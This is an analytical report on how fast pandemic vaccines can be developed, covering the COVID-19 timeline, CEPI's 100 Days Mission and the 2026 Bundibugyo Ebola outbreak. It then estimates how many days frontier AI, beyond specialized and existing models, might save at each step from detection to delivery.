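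About 1 million deaths a year is a reasonable middle estimate. Fan and colleagues estimate 720,000 a year from influenza alone. Coronaviruses add 56% to influenza deaths in the simulations, and adding the same proportion to 720,000 gives 1.1 million. The average since 1901 is at least that high if the 1918 death rate still applies, but about half as high if modern medicine would have saved most of the people who died in 1918.

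## What does a vaccine in 100 days require, and where does the time go?

How soon people can get vaccinated largely determines how many of the million or so expected pandemic deaths a year the world could avert. For COVID-19, the first dose outside a trial came 332 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Moderna had finished designing its vaccine, one of the first to pass a large trial, by day 2. Testing took most of the remaining time, and most of the world then waited longer because doses were scarce.

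### Where the 332 days went

Two mRNA vaccines, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and the other from Moderna, were the first to pass large trials. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for one of the virus's proteins. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it.

| Event in 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech | Day | Moderna | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the genome | January 11 | 0 | January 11 | 0 |
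| Company settles on a design | July, from several candidates | – | January 13 | 2 |
| First human dose | April 23 | 103 | March 16 | 65 |
| Large trial starts | July 27 | 198 | July 27 | 198 |
| First efficacy result | November 9 | 303 | November 16 | 310 |
| First authorization | December 2 (UK) | 326 | December 18 (US) | 342 |
| First dose outside a trial | December 8 | 332 | December 21 | 345 |

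Moderna made its first batch for human use in 25 days. It spent another 17 days checking the batch before shipping it, and the first volunteer got a dose 21 days later. Small trials then had to find a dose that produced plenty of antibodies without making people too ill. Moderna's and BioNTech's vaccines both needed two doses three or four weeks apart, so each round of testing took more than a month. Moderna began testing in people 38 days before BioNTech, but their large trials started on the same day.

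A large trial gives half of its volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, then waits for people to fall ill. In Pfizer's trial of more than 43,000 people, the final analysis counted 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The efficacy was therefore 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The time such a trial needs is roughly

weeks of waiting ≈ cases needed / (people on placebo × weekly chance of falling ill)

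If 20,000 people in a trial receive a placebo and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling ill each week, it takes eight weeks for 160 of them to fall ill. If restrictions cut that chance to 1 in 5,000, it takes 40 weeks. Restrictions that protect the public until a vaccine arrives therefore also slow the trial, unless the organizers recruit more people or move the trial to places with worse outbreaks.

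Near the end, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held up the US application by requiring two months of safety follow-up after the second dose for at least half of the participants. Pfizer applied on November 20, eleven days after its first efficacy result. British regulators had been reviewing the data as they came in, and authorized the vaccine 23 days after that result.

The length of the clinical trials determined how soon the vaccines were ready. Pfizer and BioNTech took 200 days to get from the first human dose to the first efficacy result, and Moderna took 245. Having a perfect vaccine design on the day the genome was published would have saved Moderna only two days.

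Manufacturing delayed vaccination for almost everyone. Pfizer, for example, halved its 2020 target from 100 million doses to 50 million because of supply problems. The very first dose wasn't delayed, because companies and governments paid for production before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

Manufacturing can also delay the first dose. In the 2009 flu pandemic, regulators approved vaccines without large efficacy trials, treating them as new versions of the yearly flu vaccine. But manufacturers grew most of the vaccine in chicken eggs, which was slow. Americans got their first doses in October, more than five months after scientists identified the virus.

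### Fitting the work into 100 days

Each of the two large COVID-19 trials took more than 100 days to produce a result. To have a vaccine ready in 100 days, regulators would therefore have to authorize it on other evidence, then check how well it works once people are receiving it.

The first mRNA COVID-19 vaccine took just under a year to reach authorization, but some updates for new strains took only two to three months, according to CEPI's strategy for 2027 to 2031. In 2022, for example, the FDA asked for a booster against the latest Omicron variants on June 30 and authorized it on August 31, relying on animal tests of the new version and human trials of similar vaccines.

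Regulators could do this because they knew the technology and could compare antibody levels with those of people protected by earlier vaccines. A measurement that predicts protection is called a correlate of protection. Nobody has one for a virus that has just appeared, which is the main reason the 100 Days Mission is harder than updating a booster.

To save time, CEPI plans to study whole families of viruses before an outbreak. For each family, it would collect genetic sequences and vaccine designs, test some of the designs in animals, and take a vaccine against one member through early human trials. If a relative of that virus then emerges, developers would already know which protein to target and have some idea of what immune response to look for. In 2020, developers benefited from earlier work on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. A vaccine against a virus from a family that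 nobody has studied would take longer to develop.

CEPI plans to cover about three-quarters of the virus families that the World Health Organization (WHO) considers most dangerous. It does not plan to cover influenza's family, although influenza causes most of the deaths in the simulations by Madhav and colleagues. This omission is less serious because companies already make new influenza vaccines every year, but the 2009 influenza pandemic suggests that they would need to make them faster to meet a 100-day target.

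The plan also relies on vaccine platforms, technologies that manufacturers can adapt to a new virus by changing one component. Because the rest of the vaccine stays the same, factories can use the same process and regulators can draw on earlier safety data. CEPI thinks platforms with a licensed product save the most time, but it warns that most national regulators have no clear rules for using what they already know about a platform, so the data they ask for can vary even within one agency.

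Trials need preparation too. Before an outbreak, hospitals can agree on a protocol, train staff and get ethical approval, leaving only the details of the virus to fill in. Regulators can review results as they arrive, as the British regulator did in 2020. CEPI also wants production near likely outbreaks, and already works with five manufacturers in Latin America, Africa and Asia. It aims to have platforms built into a complete system, from research to production, in at least one region by the end of 2031.

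Authorizing a vaccine so early means knowing less about its safety. If none of n volunteers has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A trial that vaccinates 20,000 people can therefore miss a side effect that affects 1 in 7,000, and a trial that vaccinates 1,000 can miss a side effect that affects 1 in 350. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 people, and doctors noticed the clots only after millions had received it. In a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, the lives saved by moving faster would far outweigh a risk of that size. The same risk is harder to justify in the first weeks of an outbreak that may die out by itself.

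### What "ready" means

CEPI's 100-day target is for a vaccine to be ready for initial authorization and manufacturing at scale. Most people would still be unvaccinated on day 100. The estimate of 8.33 million additional lives saved assumes that factories also have a large supply ready by then. They would have to start production weeks earlier, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

The result also depends on when the 100 days begin. In the same estimate, they begin when the genome is published, but the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, a temporary body that tracks the mission, counts from the day a threat is declared. WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, 19 days after the genome came out. Starting then would move day 100 from April 20 to May 9. At 25,000 to 36,000 lives a day, that would mean 475,000 to 684,000 more lives lost.

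### How quickly have recent trials started?

When an experimental vaccine already exists, researchers can start a trial within days of an outbreak being detected. Rwanda began testing one against Marburg virus in 2024, 10 days after detecting an outbreak. CEPI credits that speed to preparation across the health system as well as the supply of doses. In Uganda in 2025, researchers began vaccinating people against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after the government declared an outbreak. Both outbreaks ended within three months, with too few cases to show whether the vaccines worked.

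A much harder test came in 2026, when another relative of Ebola, Bundibugyo virus, began spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). No vaccine against it had been tested in people. In CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* (2026), deputy head Aurélia Nguyen calls the outbreak a "real-world stress test" of the mission.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days after the emergency declaration |
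|---|---|---|
| WHO receives its first alert about an unknown illness | May 5 | −12 |
| Authorities declare a Bundibugyo outbreak | May 15 | −2 |
| WHO declares an international emergency | May 17 | 0 |
| Manufacturer reports having 620,000 doses | July 13 | 57 |
| Oxford announces the first human dose | July 24 | 68 |
| Efficacy trial starts with a vaccine against a different Ebola virus | October 23 | 159 |
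| First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo enters that trial | November 30 | 197 |

Identifying the Bundibugyo virus as the cause of the Ebola outbreak took ten days from WHO's first alert. Gavi's *Bundibugyo, the rare virus causing a deadly new Ebola outbreak* (2026) explains that standard field tests often miss this virus, and that conflict in the region made better tests hard to get.

The University of Oxford then adapted the technology behind the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, which uses a modified virus to carry a gene into the body's cells. Gavi's *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) explains that the virus now carries instructions for a Bundibugyo protein instead of one from the COVID-19 virus. Oxford went from concept to clinical testing in eight weeks, according to Xinhua's *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine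 trial* (2026). It gave the first dose about 70 days after the outbreak was declared. In 2020, using the same technology, it gave its first COVID-19 dose 103 days after the genome was published. The new vaccine took about a third less time, but Oxford was still no faster than Moderna in 2020.

Production was even faster. Reuters' *Oxford begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* reports that the Serum Institute of India made about 620,000 doses within two weeks. It had made them by July 13, before the first volunteer received one, but the first participant in the efficacy trial didn't get the vaccine until 140 days later. A faster design or factory would have made little difference, because the vaccine first had to go through a safety trial. Experts advising WHO then reviewed the results in October before recommending the vaccine for the trial in the DRC.

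Safety testing can't explain all of the delay. The DRC's efficacy trial started with Ervebo, a vaccine that is licensed against the most common Ebola virus and might give some protection against Bundibugyo. Doses for the trial had arrived by late August, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola at 100 days*, but the first participants received them about two months later.

The trial vaccinates contacts of confirmed patients, an approach called ring vaccination. It works only if health workers find patients and their contacts quickly. At the 100-day mark, CEPI's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* warned that case reporting and contact tracing were far too weak to support a vaccine rollout, and that late-stage trials would be delayed without another $128 million. In November, WHO counted 720 deaths over three weeks, 452 of them outside treatment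 centers. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), insecurity was the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

By November 30, the DRC had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, and no vaccine had been approved, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). A WHO official quoted in Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* expected results several months after the trial's October start.

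Bundibugyo is a poor guide to how many days a vaccine would take in another COVID-19, because a pandemic that reached rich countries would attract much more money and their hospitals could start large trials sooner. It is better evidence of which steps have become fast. Developers can now produce a candidate and hundreds of thousands of doses within two months, but testing still takes much longer when nobody has tried a vaccine against the virus.

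### Progress and funding in 2026

In its strategy, CEPI calls the 100 Days Mission achievable in the "not-too-distant future". The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat concluded in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), published in January, that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". CEPI had a reason to sound hopeful because it was seeking money for its next five years, and the Secretariat's more detailed figures support the less optimistic view.

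The Secretariat tracks 13 dangerous viruses. In the latest year, only three vaccine candidates, one each against Ebola, Rift Valley fever and mpox, moved to a later stage of human trials. The Secretariat also tracks the scientific and regulatory groundwork that makes development faster, including correlates of protection, which are immune measurements that predict whether a vaccine protects people. A 100-day authorization would depend on having a correlate, but the only additions that year were official descriptions of what mpox vaccines and treatments should achieve.

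Manufacturing and regulation made more progress. Nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet WHO's standard for a stable, well-functioning system, and several African manufacturers are expanding. Funding for adaptable technologies such as vaccine platforms also rose by 21% in the 2024 financial year.

Funding for COVID-19 research fell by 18% in the same year, to $1.5 billion, and funding for research on the other priority diseases fell by 29%. Research on H5N1 bird flu received just $50 million, even though the virus had spread to American dairy cattle and infected some people. The Secretariat compares that amount with spending on SARS and MERS before COVID-19.

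The US government was the largest funder for all but three of the diseases, so its decisions affect almost the whole field. In August 2025, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the US agency that pays for medical countermeasures, ended 22 mRNA projects. The government valued them at $500 million, but the Secretariat thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid, so the actual cut may have been smaller. The United States also closed its program for improved COVID-19 vaccines and its research centers for antiviral drugs.

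The mRNA cuts matter for the 100-day goal because mRNA technology delivered new COVID-19 vaccines in two to three months. Other funders still support it, including CEPI, which is paying for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against Bundibugyo. Doses of that vaccine had reached the DRC by the end of November. The US State Department contributes to the same CEPI program, so the United States has not completely withdrawn its support.

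CEPI hopes to make the mission a reality, but the goals in its new strategy are modest. It expects to have a licensed vaccine against Lassa fever by the end of 2031. It plans to bring vaccines against Nipah, MERS and Rift Valley fever to mid-stage trials, with reserves of experimental doses for use in outbreaks. It also wants four new vaccines against viruses from other parts of the high-risk families to reach early human trials. If it succeeds, more outbreaks will begin with doses available to test, as those in Rwanda and Uganda did. Doses against a new virus from a neglected family could still take as long as those against Bundibugyo.

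### Factories that stand ready

Spending more on manufacturing could speed up vaccination even if development didn't get any faster. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan propose spending $60 billion on extra capacity to make vaccines and their ingredients, then $5 billion a year to maintain it. They estimate that this could vaccinate 70% of the world's people against a new virus within six months, which would take about 11 billion doses of a two-dose vaccine. During COVID-19, it took about two years from the first vaccinations for the share of people with at least one dose to approach 70%, though reluctance to get vaccinated also slowed the campaign.

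At their 4% discount rate, $60 billion is equivalent to $2.4 billion a year forever. With maintenance, the program would cost $7.4 billion a year, about 1% of the $712 billion they expect pandemics to cost annually. At their value of $1.3 million per life, saving about 5,700 lives a year would cover the program's cost, even without counting the output and schooling it would protect. That is a little over 2% of the 240,000 yearly deaths their figures imply. They estimate the net benefit at hundreds of billions of dollars.

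All of this requires buildings, trained workers and stocks of materials such as the fatty molecules that enclose mRNA, but not AI. CEPI, which has raised about $4.25 billion in a decade, does not plan to provide them, and leaves building factories and guaranteeing purchases to others.

The estimate assumes that the factories can make whatever vaccine turns out to work, and that they will run well after standing idle. The second assumption failed at a plant in Baltimore, which the US government had been paying the company Emergent BioSolutions to keep available for emergencies since 2012. When the plant started making COVID-19 vaccines, workers mixed up ingredients for two of them and contaminated enough of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for about 15 million doses. CEPI wants emergency factories to make ordinary vaccines between outbreaks, which would keep the staff in practice and bring in income.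 During a pandemic, those factories would have to stop making the ordinary vaccines or have enough spare capacity to make the pandemic vaccine as well.

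## How much of the gain depends on frontier AI?

Extra factories, trial networks and trained staff would speed up vaccination without any AI. The frontier share is only the part of the gain that neither these measures nor existing AI can supply. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this share is small for designing vaccines. It could be larger for testing them, though there is little evidence so far.

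### Three tests

A gain counts toward the frontier share only if it passes three tests:

- The work is on the critical path, so finishing it sooner brings protection sooner.
- A specialized biological model or ordinary software could not do the work equally well.
- A general-purpose model that companies have already released could not do it equally well either.

A slower substitute reduces the gain from frontier AI but does not eliminate it. If an existing tool would produce the same design four days later, more capable frontier AI saves at most four days.

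| Step | Is it on the critical path? | Does it need a general-purpose model? | Does it need one more capable than today's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes, if governments act on the warning | Rarely | Probably not |
| Antigen and antibody design | For a day or two in well-studied virus families, longer in neglected ones | No, though general models make the tools easier to use | Perhaps for a better design |
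| Animal and human trials | Yes, for longer than any other step | Perhaps, to choose doses and candidates | Perhaps |
| Regulatory documents | Sometimes, for days or weeks | Yes, for most drafting | Mostly not |
| Manufacturing | Rarely for the first dose, usually for the billionth | Perhaps, to pass on know-how | Unclear |
| Delivery | Yes, for most people | Rarely | Probably not |

### Detection

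Some uses of AI in pandemic defense are still plans. In January 2026, the World Economic Forum announced two digital platforms, the Global Pathogen Analysis Platform and CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine. Thomsen and Hatchett (2026), who head the Novo Nordisk Foundation and CEPI, expect AI platforms to combine information from many countries and help scientists identify dangerous pathogens quickly. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes using AI to interpret metagenomic sequencing data, which covers all the genetic material in a sample, and to look for unusual patterns in clinical, farm and environmental data.

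In the Bundibugyo outbreak, the obstacle was late detection. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), WHO had already counted 1,041 confirmed and suspected cases about two weeks after the authorities declared the outbreak, so the virus had been spreading unnoticed. A more capable model can't analyze a sample that nobody has collected, and once a laboratory has sequenced a virus, ordinary software can compare it with known ones in minutes.

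General-purpose models could help when signs of an outbreak are scattered, for example by searching doctors' notes from thousands of hospitals for unexplained pneumonia. But released models can already read such notes, and even systematic testing of hospital patients would have found COVID-19 in Wuhan only about three days sooner.

AI could also help after detection. In September 2026, CEPI put $3.9 million into three projects that combine case reports, laboratory results, virus genomes and data on people's movements. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026) says the resulting forecasts will guide the response and help plan vaccine trials. An efficacy trial needs places where people are likely to be exposed, so a good forecast of where the virus will spread could shorten it. Epidemiologists have long made such forecasts with specialized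 models, and the accuracy of the forecasts depends heavily on how completely health workers report cases.

### Designing vaccines with specialized models

A vaccine's antigen is the part, usually a protein from the virus, that the immune system learns to recognize. Designers often alter this protein to make it more stable. According to CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design*, CEPI-funded researchers took three months to do this for Lassa virus, then three weeks for Junín, a related virus, because they could reuse what they had learned. They now have designs for 15 viruses in the same virus family, and CEPI expects to need only days or hours for a new member.

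Most of that saving came from studying the virus family in advance. The researchers also used specialized biological AI models, trained on immunological and structural data. CEPI has used similar methods to design antigens for future strains of H5N1 bird flu and for the families that include Nipah and SFTS, a deadly tick-borne virus found in Asia. If one of these viruses caused a pandemic, much of the design work would already be done.

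Wahome's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* describes the planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which would combine virus genomes, epidemic models, trial results, safety data and regulatory submissions. It would propose vaccine designs in minutes to days instead of months, and researchers could use it to simulate manufacturing.

A shortage of data may limit the engine more than the quality of its model does. *How CEPI and its partners are using AI to prepare* (Jerving, 2024) reports that researchers had plenty of data on coronaviruses but little on Nipah. Jimmy Gollihar, who leads one of the laboratories CEPI funds, told Jerving that most of the easy gains from public data were over. His teams were running experiments to produce the missing data. A better general-purpose model might suggest useful experiments, but someone would still have to run them.

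Specialized models can also design binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, such as the protein a virus uses to enter cells. *Latent-X* (2025) describes a model that produced strong binders when only 30 to 100 designs per target were tested in the laboratory. More than 90% of its small ring-shaped molecules attached to their targets. Such tools are easy to obtain. Asimov Press' *How to Design Antibodies* reports that a contest to design a binder for a Nipah virus protein attracted a few hundred entrants, and that the organizers screened more than 10,000 designs.

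These models need far less computing power than frontier models. For a language model, the number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

Leading biology models have taken far less computing to train than frontier general-purpose models. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which implies about 2 × 10²⁴ training operations. Outside estimates are about 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version of DeepMind's protein model, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a general-purpose model that xAI released in 2025. Grok 4's total is more than 200 times Evo 2's and over 100,000 times AlphaFold 2's. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* makes the same point about biology in general, saying that a fairly light model trained on detailed data can design new viruses that infect bacteria,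 as researchers did with Evo.

A slowdown that stopped only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore still allow a DNA model trained with about 45 times as much computing power as Evo 2. GPT-Rosalind is harder to classify, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) calls it both a frontier reasoning model and a specialized one. It handles many kinds of biological research, and slower progress on frontier models would probably delay its successors, so those successors belong in the frontier share.

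### What general-purpose models have added

In laboratory work so far, general-purpose models have mostly helped by operating specialized ones. In *The Virtual Lab* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025), copies of a language model acted as a lead scientist, specialists and a critic. Their task was to redesign nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to attach to new COVID-19 variants. They wrote a program that used one specialized model to suggest mutations, another to predict how each nanobody would fit the virus, and physics software to estimate how tightly it would bind.

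The agents built this system in a few days, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*. Human researchers wrote about 1% of the text. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced 92 nanobodies, two of which gained the ability to bind recent variants. It also notes that nobody had yet shown that either would neutralize the virus or be safe in people. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, according to the reader's notes in *Virtual Lab of AI agents*. The result therefore fails the third test.

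Later experiments had higher success rates. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) reports that 3 of 24 nanobodies designed by language-model agents bound their target. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models designed binders with no human choosing where to bind or which designs to submit. The models installed and ran open-source design tools themselves, and each campaign took one to two days. Anthropic found that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, with at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. A typical campaign succeeds with 10–15% of its designs.

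A higher success rate saves money more than time. If each design has a 12% chance of binding, independently of the others, testing 24 of them gives a 95% chance of at least one success. At 27%, ten are enough. But a laboratory can test 24 designs at once and get the results as soon as it would for ten. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that making and testing 1,260 of the designs took a little under three weeks, so even instant design would have shortened the full cycle of designing, making and testing by only a day or two. Better models could save weeks if they made a second cycle unnecessary.

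Newer models seem to make better binders. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, its Mythos 5.1 model designed binders for three targets that held on ten times as tightly as the best entries in earlier public competitions. A drug that binds more tightly may work at a lower dose, so a factory could treat more people with the same output. But International Business Times UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions as It Autonomously Designs Lab-Validated Protein* quotes Anthropic's warning that "protein binders are not drugs." To become a drug, a binder must also be stable, safe and able to reach the right part of the body.

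General-purpose models may eventually replace the specialized tools. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that an internal model, using only reasoning and ordinary code, matched or beat specialized models on many design tasks. In the laboratory tests, though, specialized models supplied some of the sequences and helped choose candidates. About 11% of GPT-6.2's designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, and OpenAI's head of life sciences research said that key stages still need specialized systems. Even if that changes, the specialized tools will still exist, so only what general-purpose models can do better will count toward the gain from frontier AI.

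### Trials and documents

CEPI and PATH, a global health nonprofit, ran the most careful test of AI for trial paperwork. They wanted to know whether AI products already on the market could help write trial protocols faster (Wairimu 2026, *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*). A protocol sets out who will take part in a trial, what they will receive and how researchers will judge the results, and a trial can't begin without one.

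CEPI and PATH reviewed studies published since 2019 and mapped how teams write these documents. They invited companies to apply and received ten proposals. In February 2026, a committee scored the proposals on technical performance, regulatory compliance, document quality, ease of use and readiness for real work, including in poorer countries. Each shortlisted company then had to produce a draft protocol, a consent form and one other document for the same imaginary outbreak.

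Several products sped up early drafting, but quality varied widely and experts still had to fill substantial gaps. Wairimu gives no figure for the time saved, and CEPI and PATH plan a controlled pilot to measure it. Faster drafting would bring a trial forward only if the team were waiting for the draft. CEPI wants hospitals to agree on protocols in advance, which would leave little to write later.

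A company example suggests larger savings. According to Inc. Russia's summary of Anthropic's report on drug development, the biotechnology company Enveda used Claude to check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. Claude found all 11 problems that the staff had found and seven they had missed, in under three hours instead of more than 25. It also wrote the first draft of a regulatory document in four hours instead of about three months. Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose to publish these results, and a first draft still needs review. The results also fail the third test, because existing models produced them.

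More capable models could matter most in the trials themselves. A model that reliably predicted the immune response might let developers skip a round of dose-finding. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb already uses Claude to evaluate trial plans and estimate their chances of success, according to Inc. Russia.

Nobody knows yet whether such estimates are good enough. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) is discouraging, although some of its questions have little to do with vaccine trials, such as when AI would reach a certain score on a difficult exam. Regulators would also want evidence from trials in people before millions of healthy adults received a vaccine. A good prediction could help developers choose the dose to test, but side effects in volunteers would still take time to appear.

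### Factories and delivery

CEPI expects AI to help vaccine factories improve their processes, predict equipment failures, check quality and pass production methods to new sites. The project, provisionally called the "CMC AI Engine", is at an early stage, and its easiest uses are due to start within a year. *AI seen as key to success of CEPI's regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* (Pharma Manufacturing, 2026) reports that the Gates Foundation's Trevor Mundel predicted at CEPI's 2026 manufacturing summit that AI would spread expertise now confined to rich countries.

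Passing on know-how is probably the most promising of these. A new site needs guidance on hundreds of small decisions, and experienced staff can't be everywhere in a pandemic. Current models might supply much of this advice if manufacturers shared their records, but they often treat those records as trade secrets. Delivery depends even more on people, such as health workers who trace patients' contacts in a conflict zone.

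### Why the share could be large

The main benefit of AI agents may be shorter waits between tasks, which we would miss by looking at one task at a time. A team developing a vaccine in an emergency has to choose a design, plan trials, book laboratories, order materials and answer regulators. The people doing one task often have to wait for those doing another, and these waits can delay the vaccine even when no single task takes long. Agents could shorten them by working on all the tasks at once.

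One developer's experience gives some evidence that AI can speed up early drug research. Inc. Russia reports that Cody Tranbarger, the only employee of Mithril Medicine, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and went from an idea for treating rare muscle diseases to promising results in mice in under 18 months. He now works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. But human trials can't begin before the end of 2028. An AI agent might also have shortened the two-month wait between the arrival of the Ebola vaccine Ervebo in the DRC and the first trial vaccinations if paperwork caused the delay, but not if the trial lacked nurses or safe roads.

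Vaccines made before an outbreak offer a larger gain. A stockpiled vaccine that worked against a whole group of coronaviruses might have prevented about half of first-year COVID-19 deaths. If more capable AI made even one such vaccine possible, it would save months rather than days. Designers would also have years to use the AI before the pandemic began.

Researchers have tested AI-designed vaccines of this kind in people, with modest results. A team from the University of Cambridge and its spin-off DIOSynVax gave one, a coronavirus vaccine, to 39 volunteers. Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials* reports that it caused no safety concerns. Antibodies that block the Delta and Omicron variants rose slightly, but the response to the original COVID-19 virus and the SARS virus was limited. The effect was hard to measure because all the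 volunteers had already received COVID-19 vaccines.

The researchers designed the antigen using machine learning on viral sequences, so the design came largely from a specialized system. Jonathan Heeney, who leads the work, says in Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?* that his team might make its best 10 to 20 designs and test each one in the laboratory before choosing three to six. Frontier AI would have a large effect only if it predicted human immunity much better than these methods do. It may do so, because it could draw on evidence from many fields that a narrow model isn't trained on.

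### Why the share could be small

A Bundibugyo vaccine candidate already existed when the 2026 outbreak began, but nobody had tested it in people. IAVI (2026), a nonprofit that develops vaccines, said its candidate had protected monkeys, and WHO considered it the most promising one available. On June 1, IAVI was still preparing to transfer the vaccine virus to a manufacturer and looking for more money. By the end of November, CEPI reported, WHO's advisers had recommended vaccines for the efficacy trial, including Oxford's and Moderna's but not IAVI's.

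Moderna, which designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, began its first human trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine in August 2026, about three months after the outbreak was declared, and a second trial began in Uganda in November, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). OpenAI gave CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind in May, when the outbreak was beginning. GPT-Rosalind may have helped, but the safety trials still took months.

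Funding is also short. CEPI has secured $1.1 billion of the $3.6 billion it estimates its 2027 to 2031 strategy will cost, according to Devex. The missing $2.5 billion would pay for the laboratory work and trials that turn designs into vaccines. AI companies might fill a little of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, Hindustan Times reports, but a slowdown that reduced their revenue could put such commitments at risk.

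OpenAI acknowledges in its biodefense plan that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and health systems. People disagree about how much of this work AI can eventually speed up. If future models mostly give better advice, existing bottlenecks will keep frontier AI's share of the gain low. If they can also run automated laboratories and manage factories, they may remove some of those bottlenecks.

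### Limits on who can use the models

Defenders can't always use everything a frontier model can do. Information that helps someone design a vaccine can also help someone build a weapon, so AI companies block some biological requests. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes programs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that check users before giving them access to advanced capabilities.

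GPT-Rosalind is available only to approved organizations. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names CEPI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory among them. Anthropic has a similar program that loosens its safeguards for trusted life-science organizations. A virologist at a small university without approval may get less help from a new model than published tests suggest. If stronger models come with stricter limits, a slowdown would set these researchers back less than the lost capability implies.

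### Who gets credit for a life saved?

Suppose a vaccine saves 1 million people in a pandemic. The vaccine couldn't exist without a design, so we could credit the design with all 1 million lives. But the vaccine also had to be manufactured, tested and given to people, so we could credit each of those steps with the same 1 million. Adding these up would give 4 million lives saved.

The frontier share includes only the additional lives that more capable AI would save, assuming everything else proceeds as expected. If existing models would have produced the vaccine three days later, the share includes only the 75,000 to 108,000 lives saved by having it three days sooner.

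Anthropic's binder experiment has the same problem. Adaptyv Bio, which tested designs for Anthropic, says the work needs general-purpose models to plan, specialized models to design and automated laboratories to measure. Without the laboratories, nobody would have confirmed any of the 354 binders. At the typical success rate of 10–15%, the same number of designs would have produced 132 to 198. Claude therefore added roughly 160 to 220 binders, assuming the targets were of ordinary difficulty. A slowdown would not undo even this gain, because those Claude models already exist.

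The difference AI makes also depends on what else improves. Suppose designing a vaccine takes 40 days, preparing the factory takes 60, and both start at once. If better AI cuts the design time to 10 days, production still can't start until the factory is ready on day 60. But if government investment cuts the factory time to 20 days, the same improvement in AI lets production start on day 20 instead of day 40.

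| What improves | Design ready | Factory ready | Production starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 40 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| AI only | Day 10 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Factory only | Day 40 | Day 20 | Day 40 |
| Both | Day 10 | Day 20 | Day 20 |

Better AI saves 20 days, unless the factory is slow, in which case it saves no time. A government that invests in factories therefore makes frontier AI more valuable for biodefense and a slowdown in AI more harmful. With today's funding, design is more likely to finish before the factory is ready.

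### How many days might frontier AI save?

The estimates below are judgments about how many days models more capable than today's might save in a pandemic like COVID-19 in the next decade or so. They exclude the days that specialized models and existing general-purpose models could save.

| Source of the gain | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier detection | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Vaccine or antibody design | 0 | 1 | 5 |
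| Trial and regulatory documents | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Animal and human trials | 0 | 7 | 35 |
| Manufacturing and delivery | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Broad vaccine made before the outbreak | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 2 | 17 | 83 |

The high figure for detection is the three days that hospital testing might have gained in Wuhan. The design estimates assume a one-in-four chance that the virus comes from a family CEPI has not prepared for, in which case better AI saves 4 days in the middle estimate and 20 in the high one. The high figure for trials assumes developers skip one round of dose-finding, which takes about 35 days, and the middle figure assumes a one-in-five chance of this. The figures for documents and manufacturing rest on the least evidence.

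A broad vaccine that worked against the new virus could bring protection forward by about 200 days. The middle estimate assumes that more capable AI raises the chance of having such a vaccine by 2 percentage points, and the high estimate assumes 10 points. Multiplying these by 200 days gives the 4 and 20 days in the table. Those are averages over many possible pandemics, and in most of them AI would not speed up protection in this way.

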